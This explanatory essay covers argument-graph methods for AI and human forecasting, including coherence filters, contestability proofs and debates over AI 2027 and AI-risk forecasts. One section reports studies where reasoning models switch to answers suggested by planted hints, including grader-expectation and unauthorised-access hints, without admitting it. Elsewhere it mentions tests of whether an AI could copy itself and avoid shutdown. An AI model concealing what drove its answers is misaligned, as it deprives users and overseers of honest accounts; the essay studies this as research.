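Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, call a forecast *argumentatively coherent* when it favours the same outcome as the reasons its author accepts. To test this, a program puts the reasons into an argument graph and calculates the claim's strength with DF-QuAD, the rule ArgLLMs usually use. It then compares that strength with a threshold *ξ*₁, and the forecast with a threshold *ξ*₂.

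| Strength of the claim | Coherent forecast |
|---|---|
| Above *ξ*₁ | Above *ξ*₂ |
| Below *ξ*₁ | Below *ξ*₂ |
| Equal to *ξ*₁ | Within a small margin of *ξ*₂ |

The threshold for strength marks the point where the arguments balance, and the researchers always set it at 0.5. The threshold for the forecast is the probability a person would assign before hearing the arguments. It can be 0.5 if nobody knows anything about the question, or a figure from a prediction market. *ArguCast*, by Gorur, Rago and Toni, describes an earlier version of the test with fixed thresholds.

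In the paper's example of a forecast that fails this check, the model Mistral wrote one argument for a claim and one against it, and gave them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. This gave the claim a strength of 0.6. But when the researchers asked Mistral directly for a probability, it answered 40%. With both thresholds at 0.5, this forecast contradicts the arguments, which favour the claim. The forecast also turned out to be wrong.

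The choice of *ξ*₂ can decide whether a forecast passes. The simple tunnel graph gave the claim a strength of 0.45, so a forecast of 45% is coherent if *ξ*₂ is 0.5. Suppose only 30% of comparable tunnels open on time and the judge sets *ξ*₂ at 0.3. The same forecast then fails, because the reasons are against the claim on balance but the forecast is higher than the starting expectation. That verdict would be unfair, because the record of comparable tunnels is already one of the arguments in the graph and the judge would be counting it twice.

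The test also checks only the direction of a forecast. At a strength of 0.45 and a *ξ*₂ of 0.5, a forecast of 1% passes and a forecast of 51% fails. So a coherent forecast can still be far from what the reasons would justify.

For human forecasters, the weights come from votes. An argument gets a weight of 0.5 if the forecaster agrees with it. If the forecaster disagrees, it keeps that weight but counts for the opposite side, and if the forecaster is unsure or doesn't vote, it gets 0. A person who agrees both that excavation is finished and that comparable tunnels opened late therefore gets a strength of 0.5, and has to forecast something close to *ξ*₂. If this person thinks the late openings matter far more and says 30%, the test classifies the forecast as incoherent. The reasoning may still be sound, because the votes don't record how much each argument matters to the forecaster.

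When a forecast fails the test, it is therefore best to ask the forecaster about it. The forecaster who gave 20% after three encouraging reasons may have made a mistake, or may know about a strike and not have mentioned it. In their work on grading rationales, Karvetski and colleagues also looked at whether forecasts agree with the rationales given for them.

### What happens when incoherent forecasts are removed

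Gorur, Rago and Toni propose using the test to discard incoherent forecasts before averaging the rest. They tried this at a public science festival in London in June 2024, where 169 visitors debated and forecast up to three events. The outcomes were not yet known, so they compared the averages with figures from the betting exchange Betfair and, for the Nvidia question, from Metaculus. The table shows the average forecasts, with the number of people in brackets.

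| Event | Market or platform | Everyone | Coherent, *ξ*₂ = 50% | Coherent, *ξ*₂ = market or platform figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England wins Euro 2024 | 20% | 38.1% (83) | 39.0% (31) | 34.9% (27) |
| Labour wins a majority | 95% | 60.7% (54) | 61.4% (25) | 63.3% (6) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 59.8% (38) | 65.1% (20) | 77.0% (6) |

When *ξ*₂ was 50%, the filter moved the England average slightly away from the market, hardly changed the Labour average and moved the Nvidia average about 5 points closer. When *ξ*₂ was the market or platform figure, all three averages moved closer. Gorur and colleagues conclude that coherence improves forecasting accuracy, but they ran no statistical tests because the samples were small.

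The result looks better partly because the researchers used the same figure to choose the forecasts and to judge them. People whose arguments balanced could stay in the Labour average only if their forecasts were close to 95%. Suppose everyone had picked a number between 0% and 100% at random, and a third had reasons leaning towards Labour, a third leaning against, and a third balanced. If "close" means within 5 points, the filter would raise the average from 50% to about 54%, even though the forecasts had nothing to do with the reasons. The real Labour average rose by less than 3 points.

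Two of the filtered averages are also based on six people each. If one of the six in the Nvidia group had said 50% instead of 95%, their average would have been 7.5 points lower. The paper is inconsistent about this group, since its text gives six as the number of forecasts removed and its table gives six as the number kept. England lost the final and Labour won its majority, so the filtered averages for those two events were slightly closer to the outcome as well as to the market. But two events are far too few to show that the filter works.

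The experiment with language models was much larger and used real outcomes. The researchers turned 595 questions from Good Judgment Open into 2,923 claims, one for each possible answer. They asked four models for a direct forecast of each claim, and separately had each model build an argument graph with the claim starting at 0.5. They kept only the forecasts that fell on the same side of 50% as the graph's result. The table gives the results for graphs with one argument on each side. The last column is calculated from the other figures and is approximate because the paper rounds its percentages.

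| Model | Accuracy, all forecasts | Forecasts kept | Accuracy, kept | Accuracy, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 77% | 1,621 | 80% | 73% |
| Mixtral | 75% | 1,693 | 78% | 71% |
| Llama 3 | 75% | 1,294 | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 1,716 | 80% | 53% |

GPT-4o mini's accuracy improved most, from 69% to 80%, and the forecasts the filter removed were right only slightly more than half the time. For each of the other three models, the filter removed more than 1,200 forecasts, about 70% of which were right. When the graphs had several arguments on each side, the gains were smaller for three of the models, and Mixtral's accuracy didn't improve.

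These figures show that a forecast is less reliable when it conflicts with the model's own arguments, but it is much less clear that the arguments are why the filter improves accuracy. The filter keeps a forecast when two methods give the same answer, and almost any two methods will agree more often on easier questions. Suppose two forecasters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 49% of claims and both wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58% and be right on 84% of those. GPT-4o mini kept 59% of its forecasts and was right on 80% of them. The paper doesn't compare its filter with any other rule for discarding forecasts, such as asking the model twice and keeping the answers that match, or dropping the forecasts closest to 50%.

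The paper also doesn't report how many of the claims were false. If each of the 595 questions had exactly one right answer, 595 of the 2,923 claims were true and about 80% were false. Calling every claim false would then have scored about 80%, better than all four models before filtering and about as good as they did afterwards. The later multi-agent study by Gorur and colleagues used the same claims, and none of its single agents got more than 79% right.

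With so many false claims, even a very crude filter could appear to improve accuracy. Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true. A model calls 300 of them true and is right about 100, and it calls 700 false and is right about 600. Its accuracy is 70%. Throwing out every forecast of "true" would raise that to 86%, without anyone reading the arguments. The coherence filter may do better than this, but we can't tell because the published figures don't give accuracy separately for true and false claims.

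### Whether people judge coherence the same way

In a third study, Gorur, Rago and Toni recruited 100 people online to see whether their definition matches ordinary judgment. Each participant saw four small debates about a tennis match or an election between unnamed opponents. Each debate came with the votes and forecast of an invented forecaster called Alex. Only 46 participants passed all the attention checks, which left 184 judgments.

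The participants accepted 120 of Alex's 184 forecasts, though only 56 were coherent by the definition. They accepted coherent forecasts somewhat more often than incoherent ones (79% compared with 59%). The researchers take this to mean that people are not naturally coherent, and that forecasting systems therefore need a filter.

However, the survey asked participants whether they agreed with Alex's forecast, not whether the forecast fitted Alex's votes. Someone could easily accept 50% for a match between two unknown players whatever Alex thought of the arguments. The mismatch may also count against the definition. If Alex accepts one argument on each side and forecasts 60%, many people would see nothing wrong, and it is hard to say they are mistaken.

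The researchers also report that participants matched the definition significantly better in more complicated debates, the opposite of what they had expected. For example, participants matched it 58% of the time in debates with an extra layer of arguments and 47% of the time in debates without one. The significance seems to come from a statistical error. The paper gives the standard deviation of these yes-or-no results as about 0.25, which is the variance. The standard deviation is about 0.5. With the correct value, the *p*-values for the three kinds of complexity rise from 0.009, 0.04 and 0.002 to roughly 0.12, 0.19 and 0.07, so none of the differences is significant.

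### Whether the reasons produced the answer

A coherent forecast may still come with reasons that played no part in producing it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue that they know will affect some answers and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues found that cues in a question could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before answering. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

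*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this to 12 reasoning models released for anyone to run. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the model's reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint.

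The study took 41,832 runs. Young excluded one of the hints, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, from the main results because it changed few answers and left nothing in the text to look for. The other five changed 10,276 answers. According to the Claude judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

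A reader can't easily guess which models will be candid. Knowing a model's size hardly helped, since two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, had rates of 81.0% and 56.3%. Knowing the length of its reasoning didn't help either, since the model with the longest reasoning had the third-lowest rate and the one with the second-shortest had the second-highest.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young repeated the analysis by searching for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The overall rate rose to 82.6%.

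| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
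| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the two methods differ. A model might write that a professor favours answer B and that it will work the problem out independently, then produce a derivation that ends at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement because the professor appears in the text. The Claude judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor, and often decided that the reasoning didn't admit it. The Claude judge's question is the right one for someone who wants to know what drove an answer, but it leaves more room for error.

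Some of the unacknowledged cases may not be failures. Models sometimes give a different answer when asked the same question again, and Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we can't tell how often a model would have switched to the suggested answer by chance. If that happened in 2% of runs, it would account for about 120 switches per hint, or 18% of the cases for the earlier-conversation hint and 4% for the unauthorised-access hint. The low figure for the earlier-conversation hint is therefore the least certain of the five.

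Young also compared the models' private reasoning with the final answers users would see. A simple keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because the instructions asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room to mention the hint. Still, the gap matters for forecasts, because most readers see the finished rationale but not the reasoning behind it.

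The 69.7% figure is not an estimate of how many forecasting rationales are honest, because the questions came from exams and each contained a single planted hint, which was always misleading. Forecasters more often rely on useful cues, such as market prices, and models may be less likely to mention these. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The percentages also vary widely between experiments. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% Chen and colleagues found, probably because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous and the model may have changed in the meantime.

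The method is easy to apply to forecasts. The bus company could ask an AI forecaster about the tunnel several times without a market price and several times with one. Suppose the forecasts average 45% without the price and 58% when the system is shown a market price of 60%. If the new rationale mentions only excavation and inspections, it has left out what moved the number. But this test can catch only the influences that the bus company thinks to try, and a rationale that mentions the market may still omit something else.

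### Why an argument graph is faithful only in its last step

Freedman and colleagues present ArgLLMs as a way around this problem, because a program calculates the verdict from the graph. They compare the graph to a decision tree, whose rules describe exactly how it sorts cases. This is correct about the calculation, and no experiment with hints is needed to confirm it.

But before the calculation starts, a language model has written the arguments and chosen the weights. The model is instructed to give well-calibrated weights, but it returns only a number, and the graph doesn't show why an argument got 0.7 and not 0.4.

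A hidden influence can therefore enter through the weights. Suppose the model has seen the market price of 60% and, in the simple tunnel graph, raises the weight of the finished excavation from 0.6 to 0.9. The claim's strength rises from 0.45 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.60. The bus company would see a correct calculation that attributes the higher number to the excavation and doesn't mention the market. As before, it could check for this influence by asking the model for the weights with and without seeing the price.

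Results from both research groups suggest that the graphs leave out much of what shapes the answers. When Freedman and colleagues asked the larger model GPT-4o directly about medical claims, it was right 85% of the time. When it wrote one argument for and one against each claim, and the claim started at 0.5, the verdicts were right 74% of the time. The arguments and weights didn't capture whatever led the model to the right answer in the extra cases.

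Starting the claim at the model's own unexplained estimate brought GPT-4o back to 83%, but such an estimate can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the multi-agent study by Gorur and colleagues, Llama 3's accuracy with *New York Times* articles rose from 44% to 78% when the claims started at 0.5 instead of at such an estimate. The change seems to have reversed at least about a third of the verdicts.

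The graph is still useful, because a reader can question a weight of 0.9 whatever caused it. But the reader shouldn't take the graph as an explanation of why the model chose that weight.

### Checking the graph for errors

A program can check whether the graph is properly built before anyone argues about the weights. Developers usually use a second language model for this. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared this approach with an ordinary program that applies fixed rules.

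Researchers started with 112 short texts for which people had already drawn correct argument graphs, and put one error into each copy of a graph. Some copies lacked a required field, some had two items with the same label, and some had an arrow leading to an item that didn't exist. In others, the supporting arguments formed a loop. For example, "excavation is finished" might rest on "the boring machines have left", which rests on "excavation is finished". A program that works inwards from the outermost arguments would have no starting point in such a loop.

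The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined each of the 404 faulty graphs three times and found nearly all the errors. It did worst on missing fields, catching 93% in all three runs. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6% of them it gave different verdicts on identical input. It often misread exceptions, treating a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. It took nearly three seconds per graph, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the program.

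The program made no mistakes, but this was guaranteed because the researchers used only errors that its rules cover. The comparison is still a good reason to run the program first, because a reviewer model that flags one correct graph in ten will keep sending correct graphs back for changes. The evidence comes from one reviewer model and from graphs of three to ten items, about the size of an ArgLLM's graph. Loops and broken arrows should be rare in an ordinary ArgLLM, because a program requests each argument in turn and adds the arrows itself. The checks are likely to matter more when a model extracts a whole graph from someone's written rationale.

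A program can also check only what its designers have specified. In another test, Bąba and Chudziak had the same model add details to the 112 graphs. Where the format listed the permitted values for a field, the model used no others. For the type of reasoning in each argument, the format only recommended a standard list, and 24 of the graphs contained types that aren't on it. The researchers found these only because they knew what to look for. They suggest listing the permitted values in the format, which takes almost no effort.

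No such list can settle whether a weight is right or whether an argument really supports the claim. Bąba and Chudziak point out that systems like ArgLLMs check neither. Suppose a model mistakenly labels "comparable tunnels opened late" as supporting the tunnel claim. The combined support becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, and the claim's strength jumps from 0.45 to 0.94. The graph would still pass every structural check, because all its weights lie between 0 and 1 and every arrow has a target. Someone has to read the argument to notice that late openings elsewhere are no reason to expect this tunnel to open on time.

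## Challenging the reasons and revising the forecast

In the simple tunnel graph, "excavation is finished" (0.6) supports the claim, "comparable tunnels opened late" (0.7) attacks it, and the forecast is 0.45. Suppose an engineer at the bus company worked on those other tunnels and remembers that all their delays arose during excavation, which is already finished at Northbridge. The engineer can put this knowledge into the graph in two ways.

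One way is to add a rebuttal, "those delays arose in excavation", with a base score of 0.5. As with the earlier rebuttal about the tunnels' length, this lowers the attacker to 0.35 and raises the forecast to 0.625. The other way is to cut the attacker's own base score from 0.7 to 0.4, which raises the forecast to 0.60. The two results are close, but the rebuttal records a reason that a later reader can dispute. An engineer who makes both changes counts the same knowledge twice and gets a forecast of 0.70.

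The rebuttal matters only if excavation is finished. Suppose a survey finds 200 metres still to dig, and the engineer cuts the supporting argument to 0.1. If the rebuttal stays, the forecast falls to 0.375. But delays in excavation are a danger here too, so the engineer should also remove the rebuttal, which lowers the forecast to 0.20. The program can't detect this dependence, and nobody can draw an arrow from the supporting argument to the rebuttal, because ArgLLM graphs allow only one path from each argument to the claim. Whoever revises one reason has to check by hand whether others depend on it.

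### What the guarantees cover

Anyone can object to a chatbot's answer, but the chatbot may ignore the objection or overreact to it. Freedman and colleagues prove that a challenge to an argument graph at least can't backfire. They first sort the arguments by counting the attacks on the path from each one to the claim. An even number makes it a *pro* argument and an odd number makes it a *con* argument. The engineer's rebuttal attacks an attacker, so it is a pro argument. They then define two properties:

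- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

DF-QuAD has both properties. The proof follows a change along the path to the claim. If the change has any effect at a given step, a support keeps its direction and an attack reverses it, so an even number of attacks restores the original direction. Adding an argument has the same effect as raising its base score from zero, so the second property follows from the first.

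Under the "never lowers" condition, a challenge can still have no effect. If the graph gives "excavation is finished" a strength of 1, the combined support is already 1, so adding that the ventilation has passed inspection doesn't change the claim's strength. Freedman and colleagues also define stricter properties, under which every challenge must change the claim's strength, and argue that the quadratic energy model satisfies them. Their proof doesn't account for base scores of exactly zero. A claim that starts at 0 and has stronger attackers than supporters stays at 0 under either rule, even if somebody adds another supporter of modest strength.

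A guaranteed movement can also be tiny. The engineer's rebuttal raises the tunnel forecast by only 0.6 points under the quadratic energy model, from 0.495 to 0.501, compared with 17.5 points under DF-QuAD. The verdict changes from false to true both times.

These properties concern only the direction of the change, so a false rebuttal with a score of 0.5 moves the forecast as far as a true one. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a user notices a fallacy in an attacking argument and cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the verdict from false to true. A user who mistakenly saw a fallacy could overturn a correct verdict just as easily. The proof doesn't show that people's challenges improve the answers, and the researchers planned but did not report a study of how people use the system. The debate tests by Han and colleagues also showed that a contestable system doesn't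 necessarily start from a better answer.

### What a user can change

A working version of such a system is available online. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, demonstrate it on the forecast "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". The program draws the claim and six arguments as boxes joined by red and green arrows, with a confidence figure on each. The user can

- move a slider to change the base score of any argument,
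- add a supporter or an attacker to any argument,
- upload PDF documents for the language model to draw on when it writes the arguments, and
- type information into a chat, which the program turns into new arguments and attaches where it thinks they belong.

The chat is the easiest of these for a newcomer, but it relies on a language model to interpret each remark and match it to an argument. If the engineer types "those delays arose in excavation" and the model attaches it to the claim as an attacker, the forecast will fall. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to the graph as built, but it doesn't help an engineer who doesn't check where the model attached the remark.

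Before starting, users also choose the size of the graph and the rule for calculating strengths. The largest setting gives the claim four supporters and four attackers, and gives each of those four supporters and four attackers in a second layer. The total is 72 arguments, far more than most people would check. The developers limit the depth to two layers to avoid overloading users, but the breadth seems just as likely to overload them.

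ArgLLM-App handles one claim and one user at a time. If the engineer raises the tunnel forecast to 0.625 and a colleague who knows the safety inspectors wants to lower it, the two of them have to settle their disagreement outside the program.

### Who decides which challenges count

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, want machines to revise their decision-making to fix "any issues successfully raised during contestation". Somebody has to judge which challenges succeed, and in ArgLLM-App the user does, because the app accepts every movement of a slider. This suits an engineer who wants to explore the forecast privately, but it works badly if the engineer's manager has already promised to buy the buses and needs a forecast above 60%.

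Such a manager wouldn't have to search for the right settings. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, study which relevance weights on a graph's arrows would give a claim a strength chosen in advance. The claim is strongest when everything that helps it gets full weight and everything that hurts it gets none, and weakest when the reverse is true. They prove that every strength in between is attainable too. For the tunnel, the range is 0.15 to 0.80. A manager who wants 0.70 can leave the supporting arrow at 1 and cut the attacking arrow to about 0.29, without disputing any facts.

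Their algorithm finds such weights automatically. It changes each weight slightly, measures how much the claim's strength changes, shifts all the weights in the direction that brings the claim closer to the target, and repeats. They tried it on 100 random graphs at each of ten sizes, from 10 to 100 arguments, aiming each time for the middle of the attainable range. It came within 0.01 of the target in every case and took under 1.5 seconds on average.

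Yin and colleagues had film recommendations in mind, among other uses. If someone dislikes a recommended film, the program should adjust its weights until the rating fits, because the rating is meant to reflect that person's taste. A forecast is meant to match what happens in the world, so weights chosen to produce a particular number give no evidence for it. In the film example, the user wants to lower a rating from 0.827 to 0.3, but under the formula used there, no choice of weights could bring it below about 0.78. Most of the rating comes from the film's starting score, which re-weighting can't change. So whoever sets the starting score of a claim also limits how far others can move it by disputing relevance.

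A system can instead use a model's credibility scores to decide between conflicting sources. In a method for checking facts against retrieved documents, Han and colleagues use one model to score the credibility of each item of evidence and another to find items that contradict each other. In each contradictory pair, the more credible item counts as attacking the less credible one. The method accepts an item if nothing attacks it, or if accepted items attack all its attackers.

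Suppose a ministry report (credibility 0.8) says the excavation is finished and a union newsletter (0.6) denies it. The program accepts the report and rejects the newsletter. If an independent audit (0.9) then contradicts the report, the program rejects the report and accepts the newsletter. This seems a sensible way to handle a chain of objections. On each of three fact-checking tests, a version that filtered the evidence this way did better than answering directly from the same documents, although an unfiltered version did better still on one of them. But if the newsletter was right and nobody ordered an audit, the method would reject a true objection because its source had a lower credibility score.

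*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed public submissions to an Australian consultation on AI, including their views on who should be able to object to an algorithm's decision and on what grounds. Some submissions wanted lawyers, the government or other groups to be able to object on behalf of people who lack the means to do it themselves. The information commissioner of the state of Victoria suggested that people whom an algorithm may affect in future should also have the right to object. Other submissions wanted to allow objections to the system's training data, its rules and its effects on whole groups, as well as to individual decisions. Only a couple considered handling objections inside an AI system, as the argument-graph researchers do.

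A reasonable arrangement for the tunnel forecast might be to let anyone add an argument but have someone with no stake in the buses score it. The rebuttal would then stay visible even if it got a low score.

### Corrections that carry over to other cases

If the bus company asks next month about a second tunnel, an ArgLLM will build a new graph and may repeat the mistake that the engineer corrected. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, propose ArgEval, a system that keeps corrections. They tested it on treatment advice for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, not on forecasts.

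ArgEval first uses general guidance, here four sets of clinical guidelines, to build one reusable graph of arguments for each treatment. Each argument has a condition, such as "the patient is too frail to look after themselves". For each patient, a language model extracts the relevant facts, an ordinary program removes the arguments whose conditions don't apply, and DF-QuAD calculates how strongly to recommend the treatment. A correction to the graph therefore applies to every later patient who meets the same condition.

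The researchers invented 360 patients by combining different ages, tumour locations and other characteristics, and labelled nine treatments for each using rules that a cancer specialist had reviewed. They then took a version of ArgEval with middling accuracy and looked at one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. For a strong course of radiotherapy, they slightly raised the scores of the arguments against it and lowered those in favour. For surgery, they clarified two descriptions so that the model would count a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as a reason not to operate. Across all 360 patients, the share of recommendations that matched the labels rose from 80% to 88%.

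The two changes produced about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240, which is impressive. It helped that the cases were so alike. The thalamus was one of only three tumour locations in the set, so the clarified descriptions could affect 120 patients at once. The corrected version got only about three more labels right than asking the same model directly, and the researchers knew the correct labels when they made the corrections.

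People who correct forecasts don't have that advantage. In a reusable graph for tunnels, the engineer might make "comparable tunnels opened late" apply only while excavation continues. If the engineer is right, forecasts for later tunnels will improve without further work. If the delays came from safety inspections instead, those forecasts will all be too high, and nobody will find out until several tunnels have opened late. People should therefore check a correction more carefully before adding it to a shared graph than before using it for a single forecast.

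### Whether the number or the rationale is more useful

All these methods assume that a reader wants to see the reasons. Forecasters disagree about how much that matters, especially for distant events.

Some argue that the facts and models behind a forecast are usually more valuable than the final figure, and that forecasting as now practised discards most of them. Tournaments need 30 to 50 questions to identify the best forecasters, so entrants do best by getting roughly the right answer on each question and moving on. Some top forecasters have spent longer preparing a talk about one question than they would spend forecasting a typical question with large prizes at stake. When platforms do publish reasons, they tend to appear as many comments of uneven quality, and a reader who wants to know why the crowd's forecast is 45% has to read the whole discussion.

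On this view, decision-makers also need more than a number. Senior people often glance at a forecaster's calibration record, accept it, and then ask how they should use the forecast. A good rationale would link each key fact to its source and include a model with numbers that readers can replace. If the bus company thinks inspections will take eight months instead of twelve, it should be able to enter eight and see how the forecast changes. The case for such a rationale is strongest where forecasters have a weak record, because readers then have less reason to take a number on trust. As of 2024, the Metaculus community's Brier score was 0.182 on questions about AI, worse than its overall score of 0.11.

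Critics reply that written reasons take a lot of work and are often unnecessary. People use weather forecasts every day without knowing how meteorologists produce them, because the forecasts have a record of being reliable. A number can be useful even without a record. People can use it to see what others believe, notice when opinion shifts, and find the disagreements worth discussing in detail. If forecasters had to build a full model for every question, forecasting would turn into general research, and there would be far fewer forecasts. Critics also suspect that some people who ask for reasons just don't trust the forecast. Given a rationale written by an AI, these people may only switch from complaining that the forecaster made up the number to complaining that the AI made up the reasons.

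Both sides have a point, as the bus company's decision shows. Suppose ordering vehicles now would gain the company £300,000 if the tunnel opens on time and lose it £200,000 otherwise. Ordering pays on average if the chance of an on-time opening is above 40%, so a company that trusts the 45% forecast can act on it without reading the argument behind it. But if the safety inspectors go on strike next week, the company needs to know whether the forecast already allowed for slow inspections, and it can't learn that from the number alone.

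Reasons also help when combining forecasts, because they can show whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence, which must be known to calculate the combined probability. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50% and end at 70%, so each has multiplied the odds by 7/3. If they relied on separate evidence, together their evidence justifies odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both relied on the same progress report, the answer is still 70%.

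The critics seem to be right that a number is often enough for short-range questions on which forecasters have a good record. Nobody has a comparable record for events decades away, so readers have to rely more on the reasons for those forecasts. Two public disputes about AI show how much challenging a forecast's reasons can achieve.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote an accompanying model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. They published their assumptions and code so critics could examine them, as advocates of written rationales recommend.

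One version of the model extrapolated the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The horizon had been doubling every few months. The authors gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main objections was mathematical. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

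10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which never exceeds 10*T*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started.

An example shows how little the starting point matters. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

| Horizon today | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
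|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

If today's systems were 900 times worse, the forecast would be 44 months later in the steady case but only 11 months later in the accelerating one. The accelerating forecast therefore hardly depends on what AI can do today and rests almost entirely on the assumption that progress will accelerate.

The critique also found that a graph the authors had shared did not show the curve their model used. It questioned the model's estimates of how much AI was already speeding up research, and showed that several very different curves fitted the past data about equally well.

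In his reply, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that if AI systems eventually manage tasks of any length that people can manage, their horizon becomes unlimited, which steady doubling would never achieve. The doublings may also get easier, because a system that can work for a month may need few new skills to work for two. In December 2025 the group published a new model, which put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old one did. The group attributed the change mainly to assuming smaller speed-ups of AI research before coding is fully automated. This was one of the issues titotal had raised, but that doesn't show that the critique caused the change.

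An outsider could establish that the graph was wrong and that the accelerating curve became infinite at a fixed date, without waiting for a superhuman coder, because the authors had published their work. A bare forecast of "2028" would have given titotal nothing to check. But neither side could show whether progress would accelerate. The data fitted both kinds of curve, and Lifland argued that the horizon must eventually grow faster than steady doubling, but that doesn't mean it will do so within a few years. The two sides also still disagreed about whether a model this uncertain should influence anyone's plans. Lifland thought an explicit best guess was better than an unstated one, while titotal thought the model's apparent rigour would lead people to trust it too much.

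### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more organised way to challenge reasons. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes its *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 22 people with very different estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100.

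| Group | Members | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 11 specialists | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 9 superforecasters and 2 specialists | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The participants spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading and debating each other's arguments, forecasting dozens of related questions, and looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. They averaged about 55 hours each. The sceptics averaged about 80, which implies roughly 30 for the concerned group.

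By the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The gap had narrowed by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The institute concluded that neither side had moved substantially towards the other.

To measure how much a crux matters, the organisers asked participants how likely each answer was and how likely they would think the catastrophe was if they learned that answer. For a simpler example, suppose an optimist gives the tunnel a 70% chance of opening on time, a pessimist gives it 20%, and they consider whether the ventilation will pass inspection.

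| | Chance of passing | Chance of opening if it passes | Chance of opening if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Pessimist | 40% | 41% | 6% |

Their forecasts are 50 points apart now, and would be 39 points apart after a passed inspection and 24 after a failed one. Averaging their two estimates of the chance of a pass gives 60%, so the expected gap after the inspection is 33 points. The inspection is therefore a good crux, because it should close about a third of the gap.

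The institute looked for cruxes about AI that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would conclude by then that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the answer could be expected to close only about 1 point, or 5%, of the roughly 20-point gap. That makes sense if both sides can fit either answer into their existing views. A concerned participant who learns in 2030 that no AI can do these things may still worry about the next 70 years, and a sceptic who learns that one can may still expect people to keep it under control.

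The institute found some evidence that the disagreement didn't arise because participants hadn't engaged or had misunderstood each other. Different expectations about the years before 2030 explained little of it, but longer-run expectations explained much more, including how quickly AI would surpass people and how well society would respond. The two groups also seemed to disagree about how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. They were much closer when asked whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

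Both sides may have been reasonable even though they failed to converge. They may have known the main arguments before they started, in which case hearing them again gave them no reason to change their forecasts. Still, the result limits what a judge can expect from challenging reasons. The project usefully identified where the two groups disagreed, but it gave an outsider little help in choosing between 20% and 0.12%, or in deciding by 2030 which group had been closer.

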